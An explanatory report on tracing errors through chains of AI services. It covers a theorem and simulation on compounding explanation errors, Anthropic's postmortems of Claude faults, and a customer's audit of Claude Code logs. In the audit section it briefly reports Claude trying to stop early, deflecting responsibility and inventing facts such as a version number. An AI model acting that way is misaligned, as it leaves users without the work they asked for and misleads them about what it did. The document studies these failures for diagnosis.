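Firms combine their slopes by multiplying them, following the chain rule from calculus. Suppose an extra year of experience raises the rating service's score by 4 points, and each point raises the hiring tool's output by 0.02. The extra year then raises the output by 4 × 0.02 = 0.08. If several suppliers use the candidate's experience, the employer calculates the product for each supplier and adds the products. If the hiring tool also takes experience straight from the CV, the employer adds that direct effect too.

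If the rating firm estimates its slope as 5 instead of 4, and the employer estimates its own as 0.025 instead of 0.02, each estimate is 25% too high. The product is then 0.125 instead of 0.08, which is 56% too high. If the employer had instead estimated its slope too low, at 0.015, the product would have been 0.075, which is nearly right. Errors sometimes cancel in this way, but nobody in the chain can tell whether they have.

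Errors can also make equally important features appear to differ in importance. The researchers illustrate this with a chain in which every model passes on its inputs unchanged. Each firm's slopes may be off by 10%. If all five firms overstate one feature's slope by that much and understate another's, the final slopes are $1.1^5 \approx 1.61$ and $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. The candidate would hear that the first feature mattered almost three times as much as the second.

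### The theorem

The theorem covers a straight chain of $d$ models and compares two explanations of the final output. The supply-chain explanation is the one that the firms build by multiplying their estimates. The end-to-end explanation is the one that a single firm could calculate if it had access to every model. The researchers assume that:

- every model is smooth enough to have a slope at the candidate's data;
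- no model magnifies a change in its inputs by more than a fixed limit, $C_1$, and the true explanation at each stage is no larger than another limit, $C_2$ (both limits apply to squared sizes);
- each firm's slopes are the true slopes plus random errors, which average zero, have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and are independent of one another and of everything upstream;
- every firm's table of errors has the same relevant dimension, which only simplifies the formula.

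They also list an assumption that the models' inputs average zero, but the proof instead assumes that the errors in the joined explanations average zero.

Let $e_d$ be the expected squared error in the explanation from the firm furthest upstream, and $e_1$ the expected squared error in the explanation the employer ends up with. The bound is

$$e_1 \le C_3^{\,d-1}\, e_d + C_4 \sum_{k=1}^{d-1} C_3^{\,k-1}$$

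Here $C_3$ is $C_1 + n$ and $C_4$ is $C_2 \times n$, where $n$ is the noise each firm adds ($\sigma^2$ times the dimension of its error table). Each firm multiplies the error it receives by at most $C_3$, then adds at most $C_4$ of its own.

With a starting error of 0.1 and $C_4 = 0.1$, the bound grows as follows:

| Models in the chain | $C_3 = 1.5$ | $C_3 = 1$ | $C_3 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
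| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.188 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.194 |

When $C_3$ is above 1, the error grows exponentially. These errors are squared, so the thirteenfold increase in the first column means the slopes are off by about 3.6 times as much. When $C_3$ is below 1, the error levels off. In the last column it cannot exceed $0.1 / (1 - 0.5) = 0.2$, however many firms join the chain.

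A chain that dampens errors also dampens the true explanation, so that limit is less reassuring than it looks. For example, let $C_1 = 0.4$ and $n = 0.1$, which gives $C_3 = 0.5$. If every model dampens all its inputs equally, a true explanation with a squared size of 1 at the start shrinks to about 0.026 by the fifth model. The squared error also falls, but only to about 0.043. The error is then larger than the explanation, so a candidate who wants to know which features mattered most would get mostly noise.

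The same reasoning makes the first column look less alarming. If every model magnifies its inputs by the full 1.4 and the noise is 0.1, the true explanation grows along with the error, so the squared error rises from 10% of the explanation's squared size to about 45% by the fifth model. This loss of accuracy is serious, but far less than thirteenfold.

The researchers also argue that the bound is tight, meaning that some chain reaches it. In their example, every model magnifies by the full $C_1$ while the true explanation stays the same size throughout. In a chain of three or more models, both can be true only if $C_1 = 1$. The error can still grow exponentially in that case, since $C_3$ is then 1 plus the noise, but how fast it grows depends entirely on how noisy the firms' estimates are. Cen words the theorem more cautiously in the slides, saying that there *exist* chains whose error grows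 exponentially, which doesn't mean that the error in any particular hiring tool does.

### Would a real hiring tool meet the assumptions?

The theorem probably doesn't fit the first service in the researchers' example, a text recogniser. It reads a smudged date as either 2016 or 2018, with nothing in between, so it has no useful slope. The theorem fits the rating service and the hiring tool better, since both take in numbers and output numbers.

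It is also doubtful that the errors are independent. *AI Supply Chains* notes elsewhere that a firm usually knows its direct suppliers, and perhaps their suppliers, but not the whole network. It calls the connections the firm can't see "hidden interactions". The extraction and rating services might both run on the same base model (an existing model that each company has customised) without the employer knowing. If that made their explanations wrong in the same direction, the errors would reinforce each other instead of partly cancelling, and the bound would no longer apply.

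If a model is smooth and always gives the same output for the same input, a firm can estimate its slopes almost exactly by taking enough samples very close to the candidate. Persistent errors are more plausible when a service rounds its scores, gives varying answers to identical requests, or deliberately adds noise to protect its model. Many commercial services do at least one of these, so it is reasonable to assume some noise, but an employer could ask its suppliers which of these they do.

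### The simulation

To see whether accuracy falls in practice, the researchers built artificial supply chains out of small neural networks. They arranged the networks in trees, giving each model the same number of suppliers, up to a chosen depth. Every model received the candidate's 12 features and its suppliers' outputs, and produced a single number. To imitate real chains, the researchers made the models further upstream larger and trained them for longer on more data.

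The "candidates" were random points from two overlapping clusters, and the correct answers came from a quadratic formula with added noise. The researchers ran 50 trials and explained 100 cases in each. They used LIME with 50 or 100 altered copies of each case, within a radius of 0.1 or 0.2 of the original. For every case, they calculated the supply-chain explanation with the chain rule and compared it with an end-to-end LIME explanation of the tree.

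One measure was cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two explanations. It is 1 if they give the features the same relative importance and 0 if they are unrelated. Similarity fell as the trees became deeper and as the number of suppliers per model increased. The average squared difference between the slopes generally rose as depth and the number of suppliers increased, in the typical case and in the worst tenth of cases. In the best tenth it seemed to shrink slightly with depth, but the differences there were tiny.

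The most useful measure for a rejected candidate is the recourse error, where recourse means what someone can do to get a decision reversed. The researchers measured how far each candidate had to move in the direction given by the supply-chain explanation before the decision changed, then subtracted the distance needed when following the end-to-end explanation. The recourse error increased with the depth and width of the tree, and candidates consistently had to move further when following the supply-chain explanation.

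Geometry explains much of this. If the boundary between rejection and acceptance is roughly straight, the shortest way across is at right angles to it. A candidate who moves in a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the shortest route has to go $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times as far. At 0.5, the candidate has to go twice as far as the shortest route, and near zero the candidate may hardly approach the boundary. The researchers capped the recourse error at 1,000 to stop such cases from distorting the results.

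For a job applicant, an extra 25% might mean another year of work experience or another course. Even if the explanation is correct, the applicant's effort may not reverse the rejection. *The Perils of Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) notes that the promised reversal depends on the applicant facing the same model again, with everything else unchanged. In the hiring example, any of four firms could have updated its model by the time the candidate reapplied.

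### How far to trust the trends

The researchers acknowledge that their training conditions were not necessarily realistic. They argue that this doesn't matter because they were measuring the accuracy of explanations, not predictions, and could even have used untrained networks. This defence is only partly convincing, because how well a linear formula describes a model depends on how sharply the model's output bends near the candidate, and the output of a random network may bend more or less than that of a commercial rating service. The trees also grow quickly. With three suppliers per model and four levels, a tree contains 40 models, compared with four in the hiring example.

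The number of samples is a bigger concern. A model with three suppliers has 15 inputs, so LIME had to estimate 15 slopes from as few as 50 samples. ELI5, a library with its own version of LIME for text, uses 5,000 samples by default, and good results may need more, according to its documentation. DIANNA, which applies LIME to tables of data, also defaults to 5,000. The simulation's end-to-end explanations, which served as the standard, were also LIME estimates, so their own error may account for part of the gap between the two explanations.

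More samples would greatly reduce the errors if they are mainly due to random sampling. The variance is then inversely proportional to the number of samples, so going from 50 to 5,000 would cut it to a hundredth. In the example with $C_1 = 1.4$, the noise would fall from 0.1 to 0.001. If the starting error fell by the same proportion, the bound for five models would be about 0.011 instead of 1.32. The error would still grow elevenfold along the chain, but it would start so low that the candidate would probably never notice.

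The researchers conclude that lawmakers who require explanations must either keep chains short and narrow or require suppliers to meet accuracy standards that get stricter as chains grow. Accuracy standards look much more practical, because a supplier can easily query its own model thousands of times, whereas an employer can't easily shorten a chain it can't fully see. The supplier would still need to know roughly how long the chain is to know how accurate to be.

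### Testing the whole chain from the outside

An employer may be able to avoid the chain rule by altering the application, sending it through all the services again, and seeing what the hiring tool recommends. *AI Supply Chains* mentions this option in a footnote, but assumes that firms would use it only if absolutely necessary, because the hundreds or thousands of queries LIME needs could raise the cost of using the services by several orders of magnitude.

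The employer has to explain only the decisions that candidates ask about, which limits the cost. Suppose sending an application through the whole chain costs one cent, so an explanation with 5,000 samples costs $50. If one rejected candidate in 200 asks for a reason, explanations add an average of 25 cents per rejection, which most employers could afford.

Answering a specific question takes far fewer runs. To find out whether a two-year gap in employment caused the rejection, the employer can fill the gap, change nothing else and run the application again. If the services' answers vary from run to run, it should run both versions several times. The EU's highest court suggested explaining credit scores in this way.

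Employers are better placed to test altered inputs than the phone company that refused CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria calculated her score from data it held itself, so the phone company had no obvious way to submit an altered version, whereas a hiring service processes whatever document the employer sends. But a supplier's contract may forbid bulk testing, and a test run months after the rejection may use different versions of the services. The employer should therefore save the extracted text, the rating and any version numbers at the time of each decision. Otherwise, it could explain how the newer versions rate the applicant rather than why the applicant was rejected.

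### Should the joined explanation count, or the last model's?

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, ask whether, when several AI systems produce an output together, its explanation should combine the explanations from all of them or whether the last model's is enough. They also ask whether either would be accurate, and leave the matter open.

The last model's explanation is the one the employer can vouch for, because the employer can test that model as often as it likes and no upstream estimate can distort the explanation. But in the hiring example, that explanation may amount to "the rating service gave you a low score", which is as little use to the candidate as a bare credit score was to the loan applicant. The employer may then refer her to the rating firm, which may refer her to the extraction firm. Hopkins and colleagues also describe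 this problem of people being sent from one support desk to the next.

A joined explanation traces the tool's result back to facts about the candidate, but it has a weakness besides the growing errors. According to *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), explaining a model requires knowing how its parts combine as well as what each part does. Suppose one service scores experience, another scores skills, and the hiring tool multiplies the two scores. A candidate with an experience score of zero can't raise her result by improving her skills, although she could if the tool added the scores. Slopes calculated at her current scores would show that better skills won't help her now, but not that they would help once she had some experience.

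*Explainable Composition of Aggregated Assistants* (2020) outlines another way to join explanations, called explanation chaining, which doesn't use slopes. If a loan service gives a low credit score as its reason, the system finds the service that supplied the score and requests an explanation from it. It continues backwards until it reaches information the user already knows, such as something she provided. The method was still being developed when the paper appeared, and it requires every service to be able to explain its output.

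Tracing a rating back to its source suits the hiring tool well, because the chain starts with a document that the candidate wrote. Suppose the text recogniser misread a candidate's 2016 starting date as 2018. The last model's explanation would be her low rating. The joined slopes would show, accurately, that two more years of experience would have helped, and she might work for two more years as a result. Tracing the rating back to the date would show that she already had those years. The employer could find this mistake without any supplier's help by comparing the extracted dates with her CV.

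## Two periods of faulty Claude output, traced by the supplier

An employer that saves the version number of every service it uses, as the hiring example suggests, can usually tell whether a component has changed since a disputed decision. Saving version numbers would not have helped customers of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, in August 2025. Anthropic had changed the servers and software that run the model but not the model itself, and customers' requests went to the same named model as before. In March 2026 Anthropic changed its coding tool's harness (the software around the model that manages its instructions, memory and tools), and customers again got worse results from a model whose name hadn't changed.

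Anthropic traced both sets of complaints to their causes and published a postmortem, an engineering account of a failure, on each. Shortly before the second postmortem appeared, a customer tried to find the cause from its own logs but made much less progress.

### Short requests on servers built for long ones

Customers began to complain of worse answers in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the complaints looked at first like normal variation in user feedback, so the company opened an investigation only in late August. It found three faults that overlapped in time, the earliest of which was a routing error.

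Anthropic was then preparing a version of its Sonnet 4 model with a context window of one million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or word fragments. From 5 August, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went by mistake to servers configured for the long window, and the answers got worse. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, sent many more short requests to the long-window servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

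The routing was also "sticky", so once a conversation was sent to the wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. One engineer might get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted during this period. Their reports conflicted with those of other users and contained no evidence that routing was the cause.

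Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and it reached all the company's channels by 18 September. Anthropic published how many requests were sent to the wrong servers, but not how much worse the answers were or why a server set up for long texts handles short ones badly. An operator therefore does not know how likely the error was to spoil any particular answer.

### How a server picks the next token

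The other two faults were in the software that turns a model's calculations into text. A model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the server draws one at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose a model has to continue "The capital of Austria is". It might give "Vienna" a probability of 0.90, "a" 0.06 and "located" 0.035, with the remaining 0.005 spread over tens of thousands of other tokens, including Thai letters. To avoid drawing nonsense, the server uses top-p sampling. It adds up the probabilities, starting with the most likely token, and discards the tokens that remain once the total reaches a threshold. Anthropic typically uses a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999. At 0.99, only "Vienna", "a" and "located" can be drawn.

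On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. As a result, an optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected the larger Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

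Customers learned something about this fault quite early, from a status notice quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In it, Anthropic said that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August, and blamed a rollout of its inference stack (the software that runs the model). The dates match those of the misconfiguration. An operator could have used the notice to find suspect answers in its own records, but only for the models named in it, and the same fault affected Sonnet 4 for another five days.

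### A workaround that hid a compiler bug

Top-p sampling chooses from the most likely tokens, but sorting tokens to find them is slow because a large model's probabilities are spread over many chips. Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, which quickly finds roughly the *k* most likely tokens. A simple way to do this is to divide the tokens into groups and keep the most likely token in each. This can drop a likely token that shares a group with a likelier one, but it keeps the most likely token overall.

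The compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips, had a bug that sometimes made this shortcut return completely wrong results. The shortcut could drop even the most likely token. If it dropped "Vienna" in the example, the server would have to continue with "a" or "located".

Anthropic's engineers had seen signs of the bug in December 2024, when they noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished if customers set the temperature to zero, the setting at which a model should always choose that token. They added a workaround, and by August 2025 they had traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, while the compiler converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4125, which a 16-bit number stores as 0.4121. If one step sets the cut-off at the token's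 own probability of 0.4125 and the next checks whether 0.4121 reaches it, the token is dropped.

The engineers fixed the mismatch in late August (the postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August) and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding the approximate top-k bug, which now reached customers.

This bug was very hard to reproduce. It appeared only for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). It also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. An operator that got a strange answer and sent the same prompt again might well get a good one, which was typical of this fault but would have looked like evidence against one.

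Anthropic's evidence for this cause varies by model. It confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, its small model. Its engineers also wrote a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors, and sent it to the developers of the shortcut. Because this test changed only the processor, it is strong evidence of the cause. For Opus 3, Anthropic removed the new code because user reports fitted the bug. For Sonnet 4, it could not reproduce the bug and removed the code as a precaution.

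Sonnet 4 also had the misrouted requests and the corrupted output. A company that received a bad Sonnet 4 answer on 30 August could find two confirmed faults and a suspected one in the postmortem, but could not tell which of them, if any, had affected its request.

### Exposure on three services

Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own service or through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Exposure to the faulty output differed greatly among the three.

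| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% at the peak | under 0.0004% |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | none | none |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5 confirmed; Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 suspected | none | none |

A company that used Vertex AI can practically rule out all three faults, because fewer than one Sonnet 4 request in 250,000 went to the wrong servers there. It only needs to know which service it used, which is easy if it signed the contract itself. A company that bought a finished product built on Claude may have to ask its vendor.

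An operator with accounts on two services could also have investigated while the faults were still active, by sending the same prompts to both. If Bedrock had given clearly better answers than Anthropic's own service, the model was probably not the cause, since Anthropic aims for the same quality on every platform. (An operator can compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on more services, because many unrelated companies host them.) The comparison could not have separated the three faults, but it would have given the operator something specific to report.

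### Why Anthropic's own tests missed the faults

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, has engineers try the model, and releases the change to a small group of users. None of these steps caught the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a stray Thai word appears halfway through a solution, the model can still reach the right result and pass a benchmark that checks only the result, although a customer reading the answer would notice the word immediately.

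Anthropic also did not continuously run quality tests on the servers its customers used. A routing error appears only there, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server gets a normal answer.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation further by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore often could not see the answers people were complaining about. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to load balancing, which seemed routine. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

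### How many requests an operator would have needed

If the company that made the model took weeks to notice, it is worth asking whether a customer could have done better by counting failures. Assume that an operator can mark every answer as good or failed, that 5% of normal requests fail, and that 20% of misrouted ones do. These rates are invented, since Anthropic published none. If a share $m$ of requests is misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from $p_1 = 0.05$ to

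$$p_2 = 0.05 + 0.15\,m$$

At 0.8% misrouting the failure rate becomes 5.12%, and at 16% it becomes 7.4%. To compare a period before the fault with one during it, the operator needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

requests in each period. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change. The squared difference in the denominator is what makes small faults so expensive to find.

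| Misrouted requests | Failure rate | Requests needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (Anthropic's service, worst hour) | 7.4% | about 1,600 |
| 0.8% (Anthropic's service, from 5 August) | 5.12% | about 520,000 |
| 0.18% (Bedrock, peak) | 5.027% | about 10 million |

During the first 24 days of the fault, an operator would have needed nearly 22,000 scored requests a day to detect it. Very few companies send that many, and fewer still check each answer. At the peak, 1,600 requests would have been enough, but the 16% rate applied to only a single hour. Sticky routing would raise these numbers, because failures arrive in clusters and a hundred requests from one conversation give the operator less information than a hundred separate ones.

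Even a successful comparison would show only that failures had become more common, and the cause might be that the operator's own staff had started asking harder questions that week.

The task would have been far easier if each answer had carried a label for the group of servers that produced it. The operator could have compared failure rates of 5% and 20% directly, which takes about 75 requests of each kind. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, it would have needed about 9,400 requests in total to collect 75 misrouted ones, compared with 520,000 in each period without the label. I think operators should ask for such a label, which Anthropic could supply without revealing anything about its model.

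The corrupted output was much easier to catch because normal answers almost never contain it. If one English answer in 10,000 included Thai or Chinese characters, a simple search through 30,000 answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An operator can run that search on its existing records, and can check code for syntax errors just as easily. Searching for specific symptoms like these is probably worth doing before trying to measure quality in general.

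### Spring 2026: the harness changes and the model doesn't

In Claude Code, the harness is a program on the customer's computer. It sends the model instructions and the conversation so far, and carries out the model's requests to read files, edit them or run commands. From early March 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and careless. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. Companies that called the models from their own software were unaffected. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been justified and that the problems came from the harness rather than the models.

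On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers, from high to medium. High effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen, and in Anthropic's tests medium effort was much faster and only slightly worse. Users disagreed, and Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff.

An operator could have found this cause without help. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the public release notes for Claude Code, announced the new default for two types of subscription the same day, and the program displayed a notice. Users could switch back, but most kept the default.

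The end date is less clear. The postmortem gives 7 April, but according to the release notes for that day, high effort returned only for business subscribers and for people who pay by usage or connect through a cloud company. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got it back in the week of 20 April, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). A Pro or Max subscriber who relied on the postmortem would wrongly rule out the effort setting as a possible cause of a bad result in mid-April.

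**Lost reasoning.** Claude Code normally sends the model its own earlier reasoning along with the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each change. On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change meant to save customers money when they returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to remove the old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn as well.

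Suppose an engineer went to lunch after turn 20. At turn 21 the harness should have dropped the reasoning from the morning and kept everything after that. Instead, it dropped later reasoning too, so by turn 30 the model had a record that it had edited a file at turn 24, but not of why. As a result, it repeated itself, contradicted earlier choices and used tools in odd ways.

The bug probably also used up people's allowances faster. Servers cache the part of a conversation they have already processed so that they don't have to process it again on the next turn. Because the harness kept removing text from the middle of the conversation, the cached version no longer matched, and the server had to reprocess the conversation. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast.

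The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. One of the experiments hid the bug in most of the staff's own sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The company fixed the bug on 10 April in version 2.1.101. The release notes for that version list dozens of fixes, but not this one.

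On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request) to keep it brief. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, to 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each on a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit on 20 April.

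Removing one line while leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged is the right test, and it gives good evidence that the line did some harm. But a drop on one evaluation out of many is a narrow result. Anthropic also says the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so it might have been harmless in a different prompt.

### Instructions from several parties

Several companies can each write part of a system prompt, a component that is easy to overlook because it is only text. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a stack in which the model's developer writes the first layer, the company that builds an application adds another, and the user's request comes last. Each party typically sees only its own layer. Users of Claude Code can also write standing instructions for a project, so a 25-word limit from Anthropic may conflict with a customer's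 rule that the model should explain every change.

Neumann and colleagues tested whether the layer in which a fact appears affects the output. They told six commercial models that they were dealing with a member of one of 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt ("You are talking to…") or in the user's message ("I am…"). Each model then wrote 200 words about each group, and another program scored the text for negative sentiment. For a described group $j$, the bias is the gap between the audiences that received the most and the least negative description:

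$$B_j = \max_i s_{i,j} - \min_i s_{i,j}$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the negative sentiment in the description of group $j$ written for audience $i$. Averaged over all groups, the bias was 0.335 higher with the system prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 higher for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 higher for GPT-4o. For the small GPT-4o mini there was practically no difference (-0.003). When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude described centrists as defenders of inequality. When the user gave the same information, the description was neutral.

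The researchers also had the models rank four cases by priority in 40 invented situations, such as organ transplants. They compared each ranking with the one the model gave without demographic information, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for reversed ones. If two neighbours out of four swap places, five of the six pairs keep their order, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. With explicit demographic descriptions, every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku moved further from its original rankings when the descriptions were in the system prompt.

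The effect of position is less certain than the paper's title suggests, because the two conditions also differed in wording. The system prompt told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. Some of the bias may come from that instruction rather than from position. Either way, an operator that sees a biased answer can't inspect a layer written by someone else, and a vendor might add a similar instruction with good intentions.

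### What a customer could establish from its own logs

Three weeks before Anthropic published its second postmortem, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD according to TechRadar, filed a long public complaint about Claude Code. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates the complaint to 2 April. The data came from an engineer, Ben Vanik, who posted the full audit as benvanik (2026) in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude wrote the analysis from his logs, which covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April.

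| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read | Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January–12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February–7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8–23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

These figures show a real change in how Claude Code worked in Vanik's projects. It read far less before editing, and he had to stop it much more often. The percentages in the third column are based on roughly 1,200 edits in the first period and 15,000 in the last, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The first two measures are more reliable than opinions because the harness records every file Claude Code reads and edits.

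Other measures are weaker. Vanik wrote a script to catch phrases Claude used when trying to stop early or avoid responsibility, and it fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he added each phrase after a specific incident, so the earlier count of zero may only mean that nobody was checking for those phrases.

The comparison of costs has a bigger problem. The audit reports 80 times as many requests to the model in March as in February and attributes much of the increase to wasted work, but it acknowledges that Vanik had also expanded from a few sessions at a time to ten or more, on more projects. The February count also looks incomplete, because it shows 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts, and a prompt normally causes at least one request.

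The audit attributes the decline to shallower reasoning and links it to the week in March when Claude Code stopped displaying the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny that the change affected only the display, and that the model reasoned as before although its reasoning no longer appeared in the customer's files.

Vanik could not check this directly, because local logs contain only an encrypted signature for each block of reasoning and at most a summary of it, as Patrick McCanna points out. The audit therefore estimated the amount of reasoning from the signature's length, which had correlated closely with the length of the visible text (0.971 over 7,146 blocks). By this estimate, the median block fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, before the display changed. It was about 560 in early March and 600 once the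 reasoning was fully hidden. If the estimate is right, it supports Cherny on this point, because hiding the text did not noticeably change its length.

The estimate doesn't fit the lower effort setting well either, since the reasoning did not get shorter after 4 March. Perhaps Vanik's sessions did not use the new default, or signature length is a worse measure than it seemed.

Much of the decline came too early for Anthropic's three causes to explain it. Reads per edit had fallen to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the change in effort. The caching bug began only a week before the audit's data ended, and the length limit came two weeks after Laurenzo's complaint. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that the symptoms align closely with the three causes, but the length limit can't have caused the symptoms Laurenzo reported,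 and none of the three can have caused the February decline.

Cherny named a more likely explanation for the February change. On 9 February Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason instead of giving it a fixed budget. The audit therefore compares a period mostly before the launch with one after it, and the new model may work differently. The launch doesn't explain the whole change, because reads per edit had already dropped from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 the following week. However, the January figure covers only a few days, and the type of work may have changed.

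Five transcripts from another customer also point to adaptive thinking. After reading them, bcherny reported that the customer's sessions had used high effort throughout, so the lower default effort wasn't the cause. The turns in which Claude invented facts, such as a version number, contained no reasoning, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but the customer who sent the transcripts tried it and still got poor results. Adaptive thinking remains a plausible but unproven cause, and Anthropic's postmortem doesn't include it.

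Anthropic stated in 2025 that it never lowers quality because of demand or time of day. The audit also suggests that Anthropic gave customers less reasoning when its servers were busy, but its figures provide no real evidence that reasoning varied more by hour after the display changed. The audit relies on the estimated amount of reasoning, which varied by a factor of 8.8 between hours of the day after the change, compared with 2.6 before. But the hour with the highest estimate had only 13 blocks and the next highest had 50. Without those two hours, the factor is again 2.6.

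Laurenzo and Vanik showed that something had changed, and a description as precise as theirs is useful to a supplier that takes complaints seriously. They could not identify the cause because Anthropic had the facts they needed and was slow to share them. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that Anthropic had declined to answer the magazine's specific questions on the record.

### Looking at the requests themselves

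Vanik did have access to one source of evidence that could have exposed the caching bug. Claude Code ran on his computer, and once a session had been idle for an hour, the bug caused every later request in that session to include an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning. He had already set up a program to inspect the model's replies. If he had also inspected the outgoing requests in such a session, he could have seen the repeated instruction.

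Inspecting requests has since become easier. The version of Claude Code that Anthropic released on 16 April, along with the length limit, has a setting that records the full text of requests and replies. The length limit isn't in the release notes, but an operator using the setting could find the new line within minutes by comparing the system prompt before and after an update. Operators can also check a supplier's claims by reading the prompt. According to InfoQ, one user reported that the instructions to be brief were still there after Anthropic had announced their removal.

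That user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits and found that the output improved. This is weak evidence for Anthropic's diagnosis, though InfoQ takes it as confirmation, because the script also counteracted other instructions. A better test would remove only the length limit. Claude Code accepts a replacement system prompt from a file, so an operator can run the same tasks with and without the limit.

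Measuring the effect takes more work than finding the line. If 3% means three percentage points, and an operator's success rate falls from 60% to 57%, the formula used for the misrouted requests gives about 4,200 tasks per version. Running identical tasks on both versions would reduce that number, but not to a few dozen. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent monitor that runs 50 coding tasks a day. A change must reach about 13.8 percentage points to be significant with 50 results, and about 2.3 with 1,400. The length limit was in place for only four days, so the monitor would have had about 200 results and would almost certainly have missed the effect.

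An operator can also keep an old version of Claude Code and run it beside the new one. If only the new version performs badly, the harness is the likely cause; if both do, the cause is probably the model or the servers. This comparison isn't perfect, because the feature flags mentioned in the release notes can turn functions on or off without a new version. The operator should therefore compare the recorded requests as well as the version numbers.

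Some of these tests depend on options that the supplier can remove. According to *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's guide to a later model, adaptive thinking is always on and the default effort is medium. A customer who suspects that adaptive thinking is causing a problem can no longer turn it off on that model to test this. They can only set the effort level explicitly and compare the results.

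## Kimi K2, one set of open weights run by many hosts

Kimi K2 is easier to check for faults than Claude, which customers could not run themselves. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K2, publishes the weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download. Many companies run these weights on their own machines and sell access. An operator that distrusts one of these hosts can send the same requests to another, or rent machines and run the weights itself.

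Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across hosts, even though every host can start from the same files. Moonshot's tests focused on tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to have other software run a search or edit a file.

### What a host adds to the weights

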